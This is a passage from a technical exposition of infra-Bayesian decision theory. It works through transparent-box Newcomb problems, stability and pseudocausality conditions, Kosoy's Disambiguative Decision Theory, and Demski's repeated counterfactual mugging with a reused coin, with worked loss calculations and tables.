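These calculations assume a physical coin. For a coin whose outcome is a mathematical fact, such as a digit of π, Kosoy described to Filan an extension in which the agent has a computer that can run any program. The agent treats the computer as part of its environment and learns about mathematics by observing what the programs return.

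### From a given hypothesis to a learned one

One-boxing, refusing the blackmailer and paying Omega are the optimal policies *for a given hypothesis*. The agent has not yet learned any of them. The designer has told it how Omega fills the boxes, how likely termites are and that Omega never makes a mistake. The hypothesis leaves open only which policy Omega predicted.

A learning agent would start with many hypotheses, and this might be one of them. Suppose it has only two about Newcomb's problem, one in which Omega predicts its policy and one in which the opaque box is always full. An agent that always one-boxes receives $1,000,000 every time under both, so it never learns from its observations which is right. But if it two-boxed, it would get $1,000 under the first hypothesis and $1,001,000 under the second.

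The agent can find out whether Omega is a predictor or the box is always full by two-boxing for one episode. The agent doesn't randomize, so if Omega is a predictor, it can foresee the trial and leaves the box empty. The agent therefore sees what a policy of two-boxing earns, which the reward learners couldn't learn from random exploration when Omega knew only the odds. The trial costs the agent $999,000 if Omega is a predictor. If the box is always full, the agent can keep two-boxing and gain an extra $1,000 in every episode. If it gives each hypothesis a probability of ½, the trial is worth making when there are more than 999 episodes.

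## When the infra-Bayesian agent matches the best policy

In Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, ranking policies by their worst case gave the same order as ranking them by their true expected loss. The two rankings can differ if a wrong prediction hurts the agent and prevents it from doing anything that would contradict the prediction.

Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, as an introduction in place of their own posts. It includes a theorem about when an agent that judges policies by their worst case still ends up with the best one. Versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes illustrate the theorem's conditions.

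### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose the agent can see whether the large box is full before it chooses. Its policy now has to specify what it does in each case.

In the empty-box version, Omega leaves the box empty exactly when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. An agent that would one-box on seeing it empty, and so get nothing, always finds the box full. It can then take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The best policy is therefore to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full.

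The infra-Bayesian agent chooses this policy. Let the loss be 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, and 1 for $1,000. If Omega predicts the policy correctly, the loss is 0. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box, the box is empty, the agent one-boxes, and all the probability mass disappears. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing a full box, the agent contradicts that prediction too. The worst-case loss is therefore 0, compared with about 0.001 for one-boxing in both situations and 1 for any policy that two-boxes on an empty box.

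In the full-box version, Omega fills the box exactly when it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Any agent whose policy is to one-box on a full box therefore earns $1,000,000. Its policy for an empty box doesn't matter, because it never sees one.

Let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000, and 1 for nothing. Suppose the agent would one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one, but Omega wrongly predicts that it would always two-box. The agent finds the box empty, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. This is what Omega predicted, so no mass disappears and the loss is 0.999.

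| If the box is full | If the box is empty | True loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0.999 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| One-box | One-box | 0 | 1 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1 | 1 |

The agent is indifferent between the policies in the top two rows, although one earns $1,000,000 and the other $1,000, because it expects to find an empty box whichever it picks. Repeating the problem doesn't help, because Omega could make the same wrong prediction every time and the agent would never contradict it.

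Kosoy notes that in some variants the agent does strictly worse than it could. For example, suppose the agent can walk away with $2,000 before it sees the boxes. The worst case for staying is $1,000, so the agent walks away, even though it could have had $1,000,000 by staying and one-boxing.

### Stable and pseudocausal problems

The agent can't rule out the harmful prediction because its policy agrees with always two-boxing in every situation that an agent that always two-boxes would actually face. A problem is stable if some optimal policy avoids this difficulty. Let ν_π be the true distribution over histories when the agent follows π and Omega predicts it correctly. Let C_π be the set of histories in which every action is the one π prescribes. A problem is stable if there is an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

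if every history possible under ν_π is in C_π*, then π is optimal too.

An agent that follows π* then has some chance of contradicting any prediction that it follows a worse policy. In the empty-box version, the other three policies lead either to one-boxing on a full box or to two-boxing on an empty one. The best policy does neither, so the problem is stable. The full-box version has two optimal policies, and neither meets the condition. Every history possible under always two-boxing is consistent with one of them, and every history possible under the policy in the table's bottom row is consistent with the other.

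A pseudocausal problem meets a stronger condition, which doesn't depend on the losses. For any two policies π and π′,

if every history possible under ν_π is in C_π′, then ν_π = ν_π′.

In a pseudocausal problem, outcomes never depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. Every such problem is stable, because two policies with the same distribution over histories have the same expected loss.

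The empty-box version is stable but not pseudocausal. Under the best policy, the agent finds a full box and two-boxes. An agent that always two-boxes would do the same with a full box, but it finds an empty one. The outcomes differ only because the two agents would act differently on seeing an empty box, which the agent never sees under the best policy.

The sources use these terms differently. Gelb's theorem is about problems that satisfy "pseudocausality", but she defines it as what Kosoy later called stability. Kosoy's note reserves "pseudocausal" for the stronger condition. (It also says at one point that every stable problem is pseudocausal, but her definitions and examples imply the reverse.)

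Kosoy considers pseudocausality a natural requirement because a real agent is never completely certain which problem it faces. If it sees something that is impossible in the problem it thought it faced, it should conclude that it faces a different one.

### Why harmful wrong predictions stop mattering

The theorem is about an agent that faces the same problem over and over. If L_k is its loss in episode k, counting from zero, its total discounted loss is

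(1 − γ) Σ γ^k · L_k, summed over all episodes k.

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent gives distant episodes almost as much weight as the next one.

Let L* be the lowest true expected loss that any policy can achieve in one episode. The theorem says that if the problem is stable, then as γ approaches 1:

- The lowest worst-case loss that the agent can achieve under its hypothesis approaches L*.
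- If the agent's policies come arbitrarily close to that lowest worst-case loss, their true expected loss also approaches L*.

The idea of the proof is that each episode in which a wrong prediction hurts the agent also removes some probability mass.

1. The worst-case loss can't be below L*, because the hypothesis always allows for a correct prediction, and no policy does better than L* against one.
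2. Suppose the agent follows π* in every episode. If Omega's prediction in some episode removes no mass, every history possible under the predicted policy is consistent with π*. By stability, the predicted policy is optimal too, and the agent's loss is L*. So any prediction that costs the agent more than L* must remove some mass.
3. There are only finitely many policies that Omega could predict in an episode. Among the predictions that cost the agent more than L*, let α be the largest share of mass that any of them leaves. By step 2, α is below 1.
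4. If Omega makes m such predictions, at most α^m of the mass remains. The loss is never above 1, so the total expected loss is at most α^m.
5. The total is also at most (1 − γ^m) + γ^m · L*, which is what the agent would lose if the harmful predictions came first and each caused the maximum loss.
6. If m is large, α^m is close to zero. If m is small, 1 − γ^m is close to zero for γ near 1, so the bound in step 5 is close to L*. Harmful predictions therefore can't keep the worst-case loss above L* in the limit.

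The second part of the theorem follows because a policy's true loss is never higher than its worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss approaches L*, so does the true loss.

If a learning agent considers the hypothesis and achieves low regret under it, its behavior must approach the best policy for the real problem. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

### A one percent chance of a full box

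A little noise makes the full-box version stable. Suppose Omega still fills the box whenever it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full, but now also fills it 1 percent of the time when it predicts two-boxing. For simplicity, assume that the agent always two-boxes when it sees the box empty. Let the loss be 1 for $1,000, 0.001 for $1,000,000, and 0 for $1,001,000.

Consider an agent that two-boxes on a full box. If Omega predicts two-boxing, the box is empty 99 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If Omega predicts one-boxing, the box is full and the agent contradicts the prediction, so the loss is 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.99 per episode, however many episodes there are.

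An agent that one-boxes when it sees a full box has a loss of 0.001 if Omega predicts this. If Omega predicts two-boxing, the box is empty 99 percent of the time and the agent gets $1,000. The other 1 percent of the time, the agent sees a full box and one-boxes. This contradicts the prediction, so that 1 percent of the probability is discarded. The loss is again 0.99, so the agent has no reason to prefer one-boxing in a single episode.

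Over several episodes, the lost mass adds up. Suppose Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing in m out of n episodes. The remaining mass is 0.99^m. In the histories that remain, the agent has a loss of 1 in each of those m episodes and 0.001 in each of the others. The expected loss per episode is therefore

0.99^m × [m + 0.001 × (n − m)] / n.

The worst case is the value of m that makes this expression largest.

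| Episodes | Wrong predictions in the worst case | Remaining mass | Average loss in the remaining histories | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.904 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.370 | 0.990 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.373 | 0.099 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.409 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With two episodes, one-boxing already has the lower worst-case loss, 0.98 compared with 0.99. After about 100 wrong predictions, each further one lowers the expected loss. In a game of 1,000 episodes, wrong predictions therefore stop increasing the worst-case loss once they affect about a tenth of the episodes. With 100,000 episodes, any wrong prediction lowers the expected loss, and the worst-case loss equals the true loss.

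With less noise, the agent needs more episodes to reduce its worst-case loss. If the box is filled anyway only 0.01 percent of the time, the agent needs about 100,000 episodes to bring that loss down to 0.04.

One critic argued that the need for such changes suggests the approach selects actions that do well across a probability distribution, when it should identify what logically causes the agent's program to succeed. Kosoy partly agreed, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn. But she denied that the agent treats its environment as a black box. Its hypotheses reflect the structure of Newcomb-like problems, so she expects it to need far less experience than an agent that learns by pure trial and error.

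### Disambiguative Decision Theory

In 2025, Kosoy restated the agent's decision rule without states, transitions or episodes and called it Disambiguative Decision Theory (DDT). The agent starts with a supracontribution Θ over complete outcomes, which include its own actions. To evaluate a policy π, it discards the mass of every outcome that is inconsistent with π and finds the highest expected loss that remains:

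loss of π = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) · L(x), summed over the outcomes x consistent with π.

The agent then chooses the policy with the lowest value. The name refers to how the agent takes a belief that leaves its own policy ambiguous and makes it unambiguous.

In Newcomb's problem, the belief contains the outcome "one-box and get $1,000,000", the outcome "two-box and get $1,000", all mixtures of the two, and everything obtained by removing probability mass from these. For each policy, discarding the outcomes inconsistent with it gives the same loss as before, 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing.

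Kosoy compares DDT with causal and evidential decision theory, using functional decision theory (FDT) as the standard. FDT assigns each policy a distribution over what would happen if the agent's decision procedure produced that policy, and picks the policy with the lowest expected loss. Kosoy thinks that FDT picks the right policies, but that nobody knows how to define these distributions in general. DDT needs only the belief Θ, which an agent can learn.

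All four theories agree on problems that Kosoy calls formally causal, as long as causal decision theory uses a suitable account of what causes what. A problem is formally causal if any two policies give the same probability to every event consistent with both. Newcomb's problem qualifies because no outcome is consistent with both one-boxing and two-boxing. The usual version of causal decision theory still two-boxes there because it treats the prediction as fixed when comparing the two actions.

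XOR blackmail is not formally causal, because "termites and no letter" is consistent with both policies but has probability 1 percent for an agent that pays and zero for one that refuses. The problem is still pseudocausal, because an agent with either policy has some chance of receiving a letter, and its response then shows which policy it has.

| Problem | Strongest condition it meets | Causal | Evidential | DDT |
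|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Formally causal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| XOR blackmail | Pseudocausal | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pseudocausal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Transparent, empty-box | Stable | Fails | Undefined | Succeeds |
| Transparent, full-box with noise | Pseudocausal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds with repetition |
| Transparent, full-box | None | Fails | Undefined | May fail |

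Evidential decision theory is undefined in two of the transparent versions because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero. For example, an agent can never two-box on a full box if Omega leaves the box empty for any agent that would do so.

### Why DDT needs repetition

Kosoy states a theorem similar to Gelb's. For any stable problem, DDT and FDT agree if the problem is repeated enough times. Her version assumes that the agent sees the complete outcome of each repetition. She believes the theorem also holds if the agent sees only part of the outcome, but has not proved this.

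One of her examples shows why repetition matters. Omega tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. The best policies include always pressing A and always pressing B.

Causal and evidential decision theory may recommend C, depending on what the agent believes about itself. If the agent considers every policy equally likely, it assigns probability one third to pressing A on the other side of the coin, so A is worth only about $1.33. If the agent is nearly certain that it would press C on the other side, A is worth almost nothing. An agent that always presses C can therefore have accurate beliefs about itself and still see no reason to change.

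In a single round, DDT also recommends C. Let the loss be 0 for $4, 0.25 for $3, and 1 for nothing. Always pressing C has a worst-case loss of 0.25. Always pressing A has a worst-case loss of 0.5, which occurs when Omega predicts A after heads and B after tails. After heads, the agent presses A as predicted and gets nothing. After tails, it contradicts the prediction, so half the mass disappears.

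With three rounds, one wrong prediction leaves half the mass and causes a loss in one of the three rounds, so the average loss is 0.5 × ⅓, or about 0.17. Two wrong predictions give the same average loss, 0.25 × ⅔, and three give 0.125. Always pressing A now has a worst-case loss of about 0.17, so it beats always pressing C.

In a variant, the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself as it would have acted had the coin landed the other way. Causal and evidential decision theory recommend defecting, no matter what the agent believes about itself. With enough repetition, DDT comes to recommend cooperating.

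Kosoy recognizes that it may seem odd to judge theories by their agreement with FDT while calling FDT ill-defined. She suggests asking instead whether an agent would want to bind itself in advance. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would want to commit to refusing to pay in XOR blackmail before any letter could arrive, and one that follows causal decision theory would want to commit to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant had called such a wish a bad sign for a decision theory. Kosoy claims that an idealized version of DDT never needs to commit in advance in a suitable class of pseudocausal problems, and she expects a similar result for ordinary DDT with repetition.

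### Adding a constant to every loss

Adding the same constant to every loss can change DDT's recommendation, an odd property that the other theories lack. Suppose every loss in a single round of the button problem goes up by 1. Always pressing C now has a worst-case loss of 1.25. Always pressing A has a loss of 1 if Omega predicts it correctly. If Omega predicts A after heads and B after tails, half the mass remains with a loss of 2, which also gives 1. DDT now recommends A, although the differences between the losses haven't changed.

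Adding the constant changes the recommendation because a contradiction still counts as zero loss. The higher the real losses are, the more the agent gains by contradicting a wrong prediction. The constant would make no difference if the probabilities added up to 1, because it would raise every policy's expected loss by the same amount. Kosoy suspects that this dependence may be an unavoidable result of learning, which requires bounded losses, but she has not worked out an argument.

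As the constant grows without limit, DDT approaches the idealized version. The idealized agent evaluates a policy using only the distributions that make the policy's own histories as likely as possible. In problems with a perfect predictor, it therefore ignores any prediction that it has even a tiny chance of contradicting. In the button problem, it presses A or B without any repetition. For any stable problem, FDT also recommends every policy that the idealized version recommends.

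Kosoy nevertheless thinks that the idealized version is incompatible with learning, because a tiny change in a probability can change its evaluations abruptly. In the full-box version with noise, suppose Omega fills the box for two-boxers with probability ε. For any ε above zero, the idealized agent ignores the wrong prediction and gives one-boxing a loss of 0.001. At ε = 0, the agent can no longer contradict that prediction, and the loss jumps to 1. The agent could not tell from any finite number of observations whether ε is zero or just extremely small. Under ordinary DDT, a tiny change in ε changes the worst-case loss only slightly over any fixed number of episodes.

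### A different condition for infra-Bayesian physicalism

These conditions don't apply unchanged to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which hypotheses describe the physical universe and which computations take place in it, including the agent's own. Kosoy at first treated pseudocausality as the relevant fairness condition there too, but later corrected herself. She says a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box problem, even without noise.

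She gives two examples in which such an agent might still depart from the updateless choice. In one, the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box after pressing either button, and the agent isn't allowed to randomize. An updateless agent one-boxes. The physicalist agent might two-box because, if it intends to press A, it doesn't regard an agent that pressed B as really itself, and so considers that agent's behavior unpredictable.

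In the other example, the agent sees a red or green light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. The light is always red, but Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. An updateless agent would one-box after green, so it finds the box full and can two-box after red. The physicalist agent might two-box after either color, because if it remembered seeing the impossible green light, it would conclude that it had to revise all its assumptions about the world.

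## Repeated counterfactual mugging: learning against paying

Repetition helps infra-Bayesian agents because every episode starts afresh. When counterfactual mugging repeats without starting afresh, learning from experience conflicts with following the prior.

Suppose Omega visits every week. As before, it asks for $100 on heads, and on tails it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid. Omega could toss a fresh coin each week, toss one coin before the first visit and reuse the result forever, or reuse the parity of a single digit of π.

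If a new coin is flipped each week, paying earns an average of $4,950 a week, and the agent can see this in its own record. An agent that commits to paying for ten weeks has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of never receiving $10,000. Over 1,000 weeks of paying, it can expect about $4.95 million, and the actual total will rarely differ from that by more than about $320,000.

The reused coin comes from Abram Demski's 2024 post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), though Demski's version swaps heads and tails. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again because of the same toss, and explains that it will ask every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week in which a simulation of the agent paid. By the hundredth week the agent has paid a total of $10,000 and received nothing, and it knows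 that it will never receive anything.

Under the prior, a policy of always paying is still worth $4,950 a week. Policies that pay only in some weeks are worth less than that but more than never paying, so the updateless agent pays forever. Demski assumes that the value of money is linear and that the agent discounts the future so that the totals stay finite.

### No policy does well after both results

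Let K be the number of weeks, and let N be the number of weeks in which the agent's policy is to pay if the coin fell heads. On heads, the agent loses 100N dollars, and it would have lost nothing by always refusing. On tails, it receives 10,000N dollars, and it would have received 10,000K by having a policy of always paying. So

regret on heads = 100N,

regret on tails = 10,000(K − N).

Dividing each regret by the amount at stake in one week and adding the results gives

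(regret on heads)/100 + (regret on tails)/10,000 = K.

On heads, regret per week approaches zero only if payments become rare, so N/K must approach zero. But then Omega rarely pays on tails, and regret there grows by close to $10,000 a week. The two worlds therefore don't form a learnable class. Randomizing doesn't help, because the same equation holds for the expected number of payments.

Over 1,000 weeks, four policies compare as follows.

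| Policy | Total on heads | Total on tails | Regret on heads | Regret on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100,000 | $10,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Pay in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | −$3,100 | $310,000 | $3,100 | $9,690,000 |
| Pay ten times, then stop | −$1,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $9,900,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000,000 |

In a comment on Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy compares the problem to traps. The two regrets do have a fixed sum, as they do in heaven and hell. But no action here is irreversible. The agent knows from the first visit how the coin fell, and it can start or stop paying in any week. It can't do well in both worlds because its income on tails depends on what it would do on heads.

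### Links inside a hypothesis and links between hypotheses

When each round has a new toss, "Omega tosses a fair coin every week" is a single hypothesis that includes both the heads and tails branches. Paying is the best policy under this hypothesis, so an agent that learns it is true also learns to pay. A rival hypothesis might be that Omega's coin has heads on both sides. The agent should refuse if that is true, but the first tails rules it out. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* treats repeated counterfactual mugging this way, with a new toss in each episode.

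With the reused coin, "heads every week" and "tails every week" are separate hypotheses. The agent's payoff under "tails every week" depends on what it would do if "heads every week" were true.

A designer could merge them into one hypothesis, in which Omega tossed a fair coin before the first visit. Always paying then has the highest expected value, so it has no regret under the merged hypothesis. But the agent can't learn from experience whether the merged hypothesis is right. Suppose the rival hypothesis is again that the coin was two-headed. The first heads doubles the odds in favor of the rival, but after that both hypotheses predict the same request every week, so the odds stay fixed. Over K weeks, always refusing has an expected regret of 4,950K dollars if the coin was fair, and always paying has a regret of 100K dollars if it was two-headed. The agent still can't keep regret low under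 both hypotheses.

Whether an infra-Bayesian agent pays depends on whether the designer merges the hypotheses. If one hypothesis contains the fair toss, the worst-case losses are the same as in a single mugging, 0.5 for paying and about 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays. Suppose instead that the agent gives probability ½ to each of two separate hypotheses, "heads every week" and "tails every week", and averages their worst-case losses. Under "tails every week", the worst-case loss is 0.990 whatever the agent's policy is, because Omega may wrongly predict a refusal and the agent is never asked to pay, so it can't contradict the prediction. Under "heads every week", the loss is 1 for paying and 0.990 for refusing. The averages are 0.995 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent refuses, although it gives heads and tails the same odds as before.

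The separate tails hypothesis isn't pseudocausal, because what the agent receives depends on its behavior after heads, which has probability zero under that hypothesis.

### The argument for paying forever

The prior is the same in week 100 as in week 1, so if paying was right the first time, it is right every time. Several commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* accept this. One compares the reused coin to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another notes that a person who expects to live another 50 years faces an ordinary finite bet. At $100 a week, that person is equally likely to lose about $260,000 or gain about $26 million.

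An agent that will later stop paying also has a reason to commit itself in advance to continuing. Before the toss, paying for all 1,000 weeks is worth $4,950,000, while stopping after ten payments is worth $49,500. An agent that expects to stop would therefore pay up to $4.9 million for a device that forces it to continue.

Demski replies that all of this assumes the prior describes the situation correctly. When philosophers pose a decision problem, they usually give the agent a prior that matches the story. A real agent has to learn what problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior, which will include strange possibilities.

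One of these is Lizard World. Its lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in every other situation. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1 percent and gives the rest to Earth, where Omega offers one counterfactual mugging. The agent refuses Omega if the lizards' reward R satisfies

0.01 × R > 0.99 × $4,950,

that is, if R is more than about $490,000. Nothing the agent sees on Earth reduces the 1 percent, because it chooses its policy before seeing anything. The standard claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that nothing like Lizard World matters in the prior.

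One commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same difficulty, since a Bayesian might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating an apple. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, because only the initial probability counts for them. A Bayesian can become less confident in the god as evidence comes in, and its designers can correct its value estimates with feedback. Another commenter suggested that lizards who reward updating might cancel out lizards who punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doesn't expect everything to cancel out.

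He also questions the argument about binding oneself in advance. Nobody has proved that an updateless agent would want to remain updateless, and one with a broad prior might well replace itself with something that learns.

### Learning after a delay

Demski leans toward learning and proposes a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P_t now stand for the prior after updating on everything the agent has observed by week t. In week t, the agent acts as an updateless agent would with the older beliefs P_g(t), where g(t) may grow slowly but must grow without limit.

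Suppose g(t) is log₁₀ t rounded down. In weeks 1 to 9, the agent uses its original prior, so it pays. In week 10 it starts to use its beliefs from the end of week 1, which include the fact that the coin fell heads, so it stops paying. By then it has lost $900, and on tails it would have gained $90,000. If a new coin is tossed each week, the same agent pays every week, because the older beliefs it uses never include the current toss. A delay can therefore make the agent treat the two problems differently without a list of facts to ignore.

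The agent is still inconsistent over time, because in week 0 it would want to stop its later self from updating. Demski offers Eventual Learning to show that an updateless agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

A stricter condition, Learning-UDT, would avoid this inconsistency. It requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to P_n. No agent can meet this condition on the reused coin, since paying is best every week according to P₀ and refusing is best according to P₁. An agent could meet it only with a prior that limits how much one possible world can depend on behavior in another. Demski compares this limit to the assumption that there are no traps. He suggests that bounded agents may satisfy it automatically, because they can believe in only finitely many such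 dependencies at a time. It is an open problem whether any prior meets the condition and is also broad enough for learning.

Another example from the discussion shows that such links, not updatelessness alone, prevent learning. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value puppies or rainbows, and it will find out which before it acts. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if it should value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if it should value puppies. Making whichever it should value has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so the updateless agent acts on what it finds out.

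Suppose each hypothesis also values what the agent would make in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbors. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100, while acting on the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after it discovers that it should value puppies.

### Paying some of the time

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that the possible worlds could bargain over a policy. In Demski's rough example, Omega visits five times, and the agent starts with $500 and maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, if failing to agree would leave both sides with nothing.

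| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. The effect of another payment on the product, unlike its effect on the expected total, depends on how much the heads world has already lost, so a bargain can include a few payments without requiring them forever.

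Whether the agent pays depends on the assumption about what happens if the worlds fail to agree. If each world would instead keep its $500, the heads world could only lose by agreeing to any payment, so the agent would never pay. Demski acknowledges that the tails world has nothing to offer in return. He imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain that he hasn't worked out.

Bargaining also doesn't remove the conflict over regret. With 1,000 visits and $100,000 to start, the same rule gives 495 payments. Regret is $49,500 on heads and $5,050,000 on tails, and both figures grow in proportion to the number of visits.

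Demski and a commenter disagreed about how much such compromises achieve. Demski thinks the agent could accept the offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, and so keep part of the gains from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one world. The commenter replied that in each mugging the agent must still either use what it knows or ignore it. The regret equation supports the commenter, since every payment the agent skips adds $10,000 of regret on tails. But Demski claimed only that an agent can choose a point between the extremes, not that it can escape the trade-off.

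It is unclear how to choose that point. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that there is no universal rule, independent of the agent's beliefs, for when its future actions should depend on new information. Letting them depend on more information helps the agent respond well in some situations but makes it exploitable in others.

### Should learnability be a requirement?

Kosoy thinks a decision theory only has to succeed on fair problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option. Some problems reward this agent above all others, but that doesn't make it irrational to ignore the alphabet. Kosoy argues that fairness should include pseudocausality, because agents can't learn without it.

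On the reused coin, for example, a learning agent with separate hypotheses discards "tails every week" at the first visit and then has no reason to pay. Kosoy accepts that such an agent may lack reflective consistency, meaning that it might want to change its decision procedure in advance if it could. She considers learnability important enough to give up reflective consistency in problems that aren't pseudocausal. According to her, Garrabrant puts reflective consistency first and would rather give up Bayesian updating.

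One critic replied that a good learning agent should learn to solve these problems too, however hard they are. Kosoy suspected that a theorem makes this impossible. For the reused coin, the regret equation is a small theorem of that kind, since it implies that no agent can have low regret in both worlds. This doesn't prove that agents should give up paying. Someone who judges policies by their value under the prior can accept the equation and conclude that low regret in every world is the wrong goal.

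Pseudocausality also doesn't determine what an agent should do when Omega reuses a single coin toss. The merged hypothesis, in which Omega tossed a fair coin before the first visit, is pseudocausal because the agent has a ½ chance of being asked to pay and so revealing its policy. An agent that holds this hypothesis can pay forever without violating Kosoy's condition.

In her comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Kosoy distinguishes physical facts from mathematical ones. She thinks an agent should follow its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience. On this view, an agent could keep paying for a reused coin and eventually stop paying for a reused digit. Another commenter had a similar intuition, reasoning that a universe with a different digit of π would conflict with other things we observe. Kosoy has built the distinction into a regret condition for a framework called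 Formal Computational Realism. She believes the condition implies something like Eventual Learning but hasn't yet proved it.

### When the repeated fact is a digit of π

An agent may be able to compute a digit of π without asking Omega. Diffractor examined this case with universal inductors. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that receives no theorems, and its prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. One makes it learn about a subject by conditioning its probabilities on relevant facts.

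In Diffractor's example, the agent has the limiting probabilities of a universal inductor, conditioned on the first n binary digits of π. Omega uses a much later digit. Because a short program generates all the digits of π, the inductor gives far more probability to a string that continues to follow π than to one that follows it for a long time and then deviates. If n is large enough, the agent is nearly certain of the later digit.

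Suppose it gives the true parity a probability of 99.9 percent, and Omega asks for money if the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, a policy of paying is worth

0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90,

so the agent refuses. If the digit is even, the same policy is worth

0.999 × $10,000 − 0.001 × $100 = $9,989.90,

so the agent adopts it. It will almost certainly never have to pay, and if Omega takes the policy at face value, the agent collects $10,000 every week.

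*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* counts this near-certainty as a failure because it aimed for an agent that stays uncertain about the digit. Diffractor considers the result the best possible, since the agent wastes no money on an impossible world and still gets paid in the real one.

The regret equation doesn't seem to apply here. It assumes that the agent has the same policy whichever way the coin fell, but this agent's policy depends on the true digit, because the digit already affects its prior. One could object that Omega should ask what the agent would do if the digit *really were* odd. The agent would then calculate that the digit is odd, and refuse. To simulate that, Omega would have to change the result of every calculation of the digit inside the agent.

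Diffractor doubts that Omega could do this cleanly. The inductor's traders calculate π in countless ways, some disguised, and many of those calculations are tied to other parts of mathematics. Changing all of them consistently would mean changing all of mathematics. If Omega changed only the obvious ones, its payments would depend on how the agent's traders calculate π, not on what the agent does. Diffractor concludes that the problem would then be unfair.

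A commenter answered with a version that doesn't involve an impossible world. At first, nobody can compute anything about the digit's parity, and Omega estimates the probability that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, when everyone can compute the digit, Omega pays $10 with that probability if the digit is even, and the agent may pay $1 if it is odd. With even odds at the start, a policy of reliably paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50. The commenter also pointed out that the puzzle concerns digits the agent can't predict in advance, whereas Diffractor's inductor has unlimited time.

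Diffractor's more general advice is to update on whatever Omega's counterfactual leaves unchanged. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a bit is 1, but only if the agent would have paid $1 had the bit been 0. An earlier bit has a 75 percent chance of matching this one. Always paying earns $0.50 on average. An agent that looks at the earlier bit first can refuse when that bit is 0 and pay when it is 1, which earns ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625 on average. Looking helps only if Omega holds the earlier bit fixed when working out what the agent would have done. If Omega would change that bit too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

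### Early policy selection and a fixed digit

An agent that selects its policy with an early market state also treats a reused digit differently from a series of new ones. The agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* pays only while its early market, which runs for f(n) steps, can't compute the digit. It eventually stops paying on a reused digit, because f(n) grows past the fixed number of steps needed to compute it. If Omega uses a harder digit each week, the agent may go on paying forever.

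Suppose the digit is odd and takes 20 steps to compute. With f(n) = √n, the early market reaches 20 steps in week 400, so the agent stops after losing $39,900 over 399 payments. With f(n) = log₂ n, it reaches 20 steps in week 1,048,576, about 20,000 years after the first visit, and by then the agent has paid roughly $105 million. If the market also receives the agent's observations, the same delay applies to a reused physical coin, because an early state will eventually include the result of the toss.

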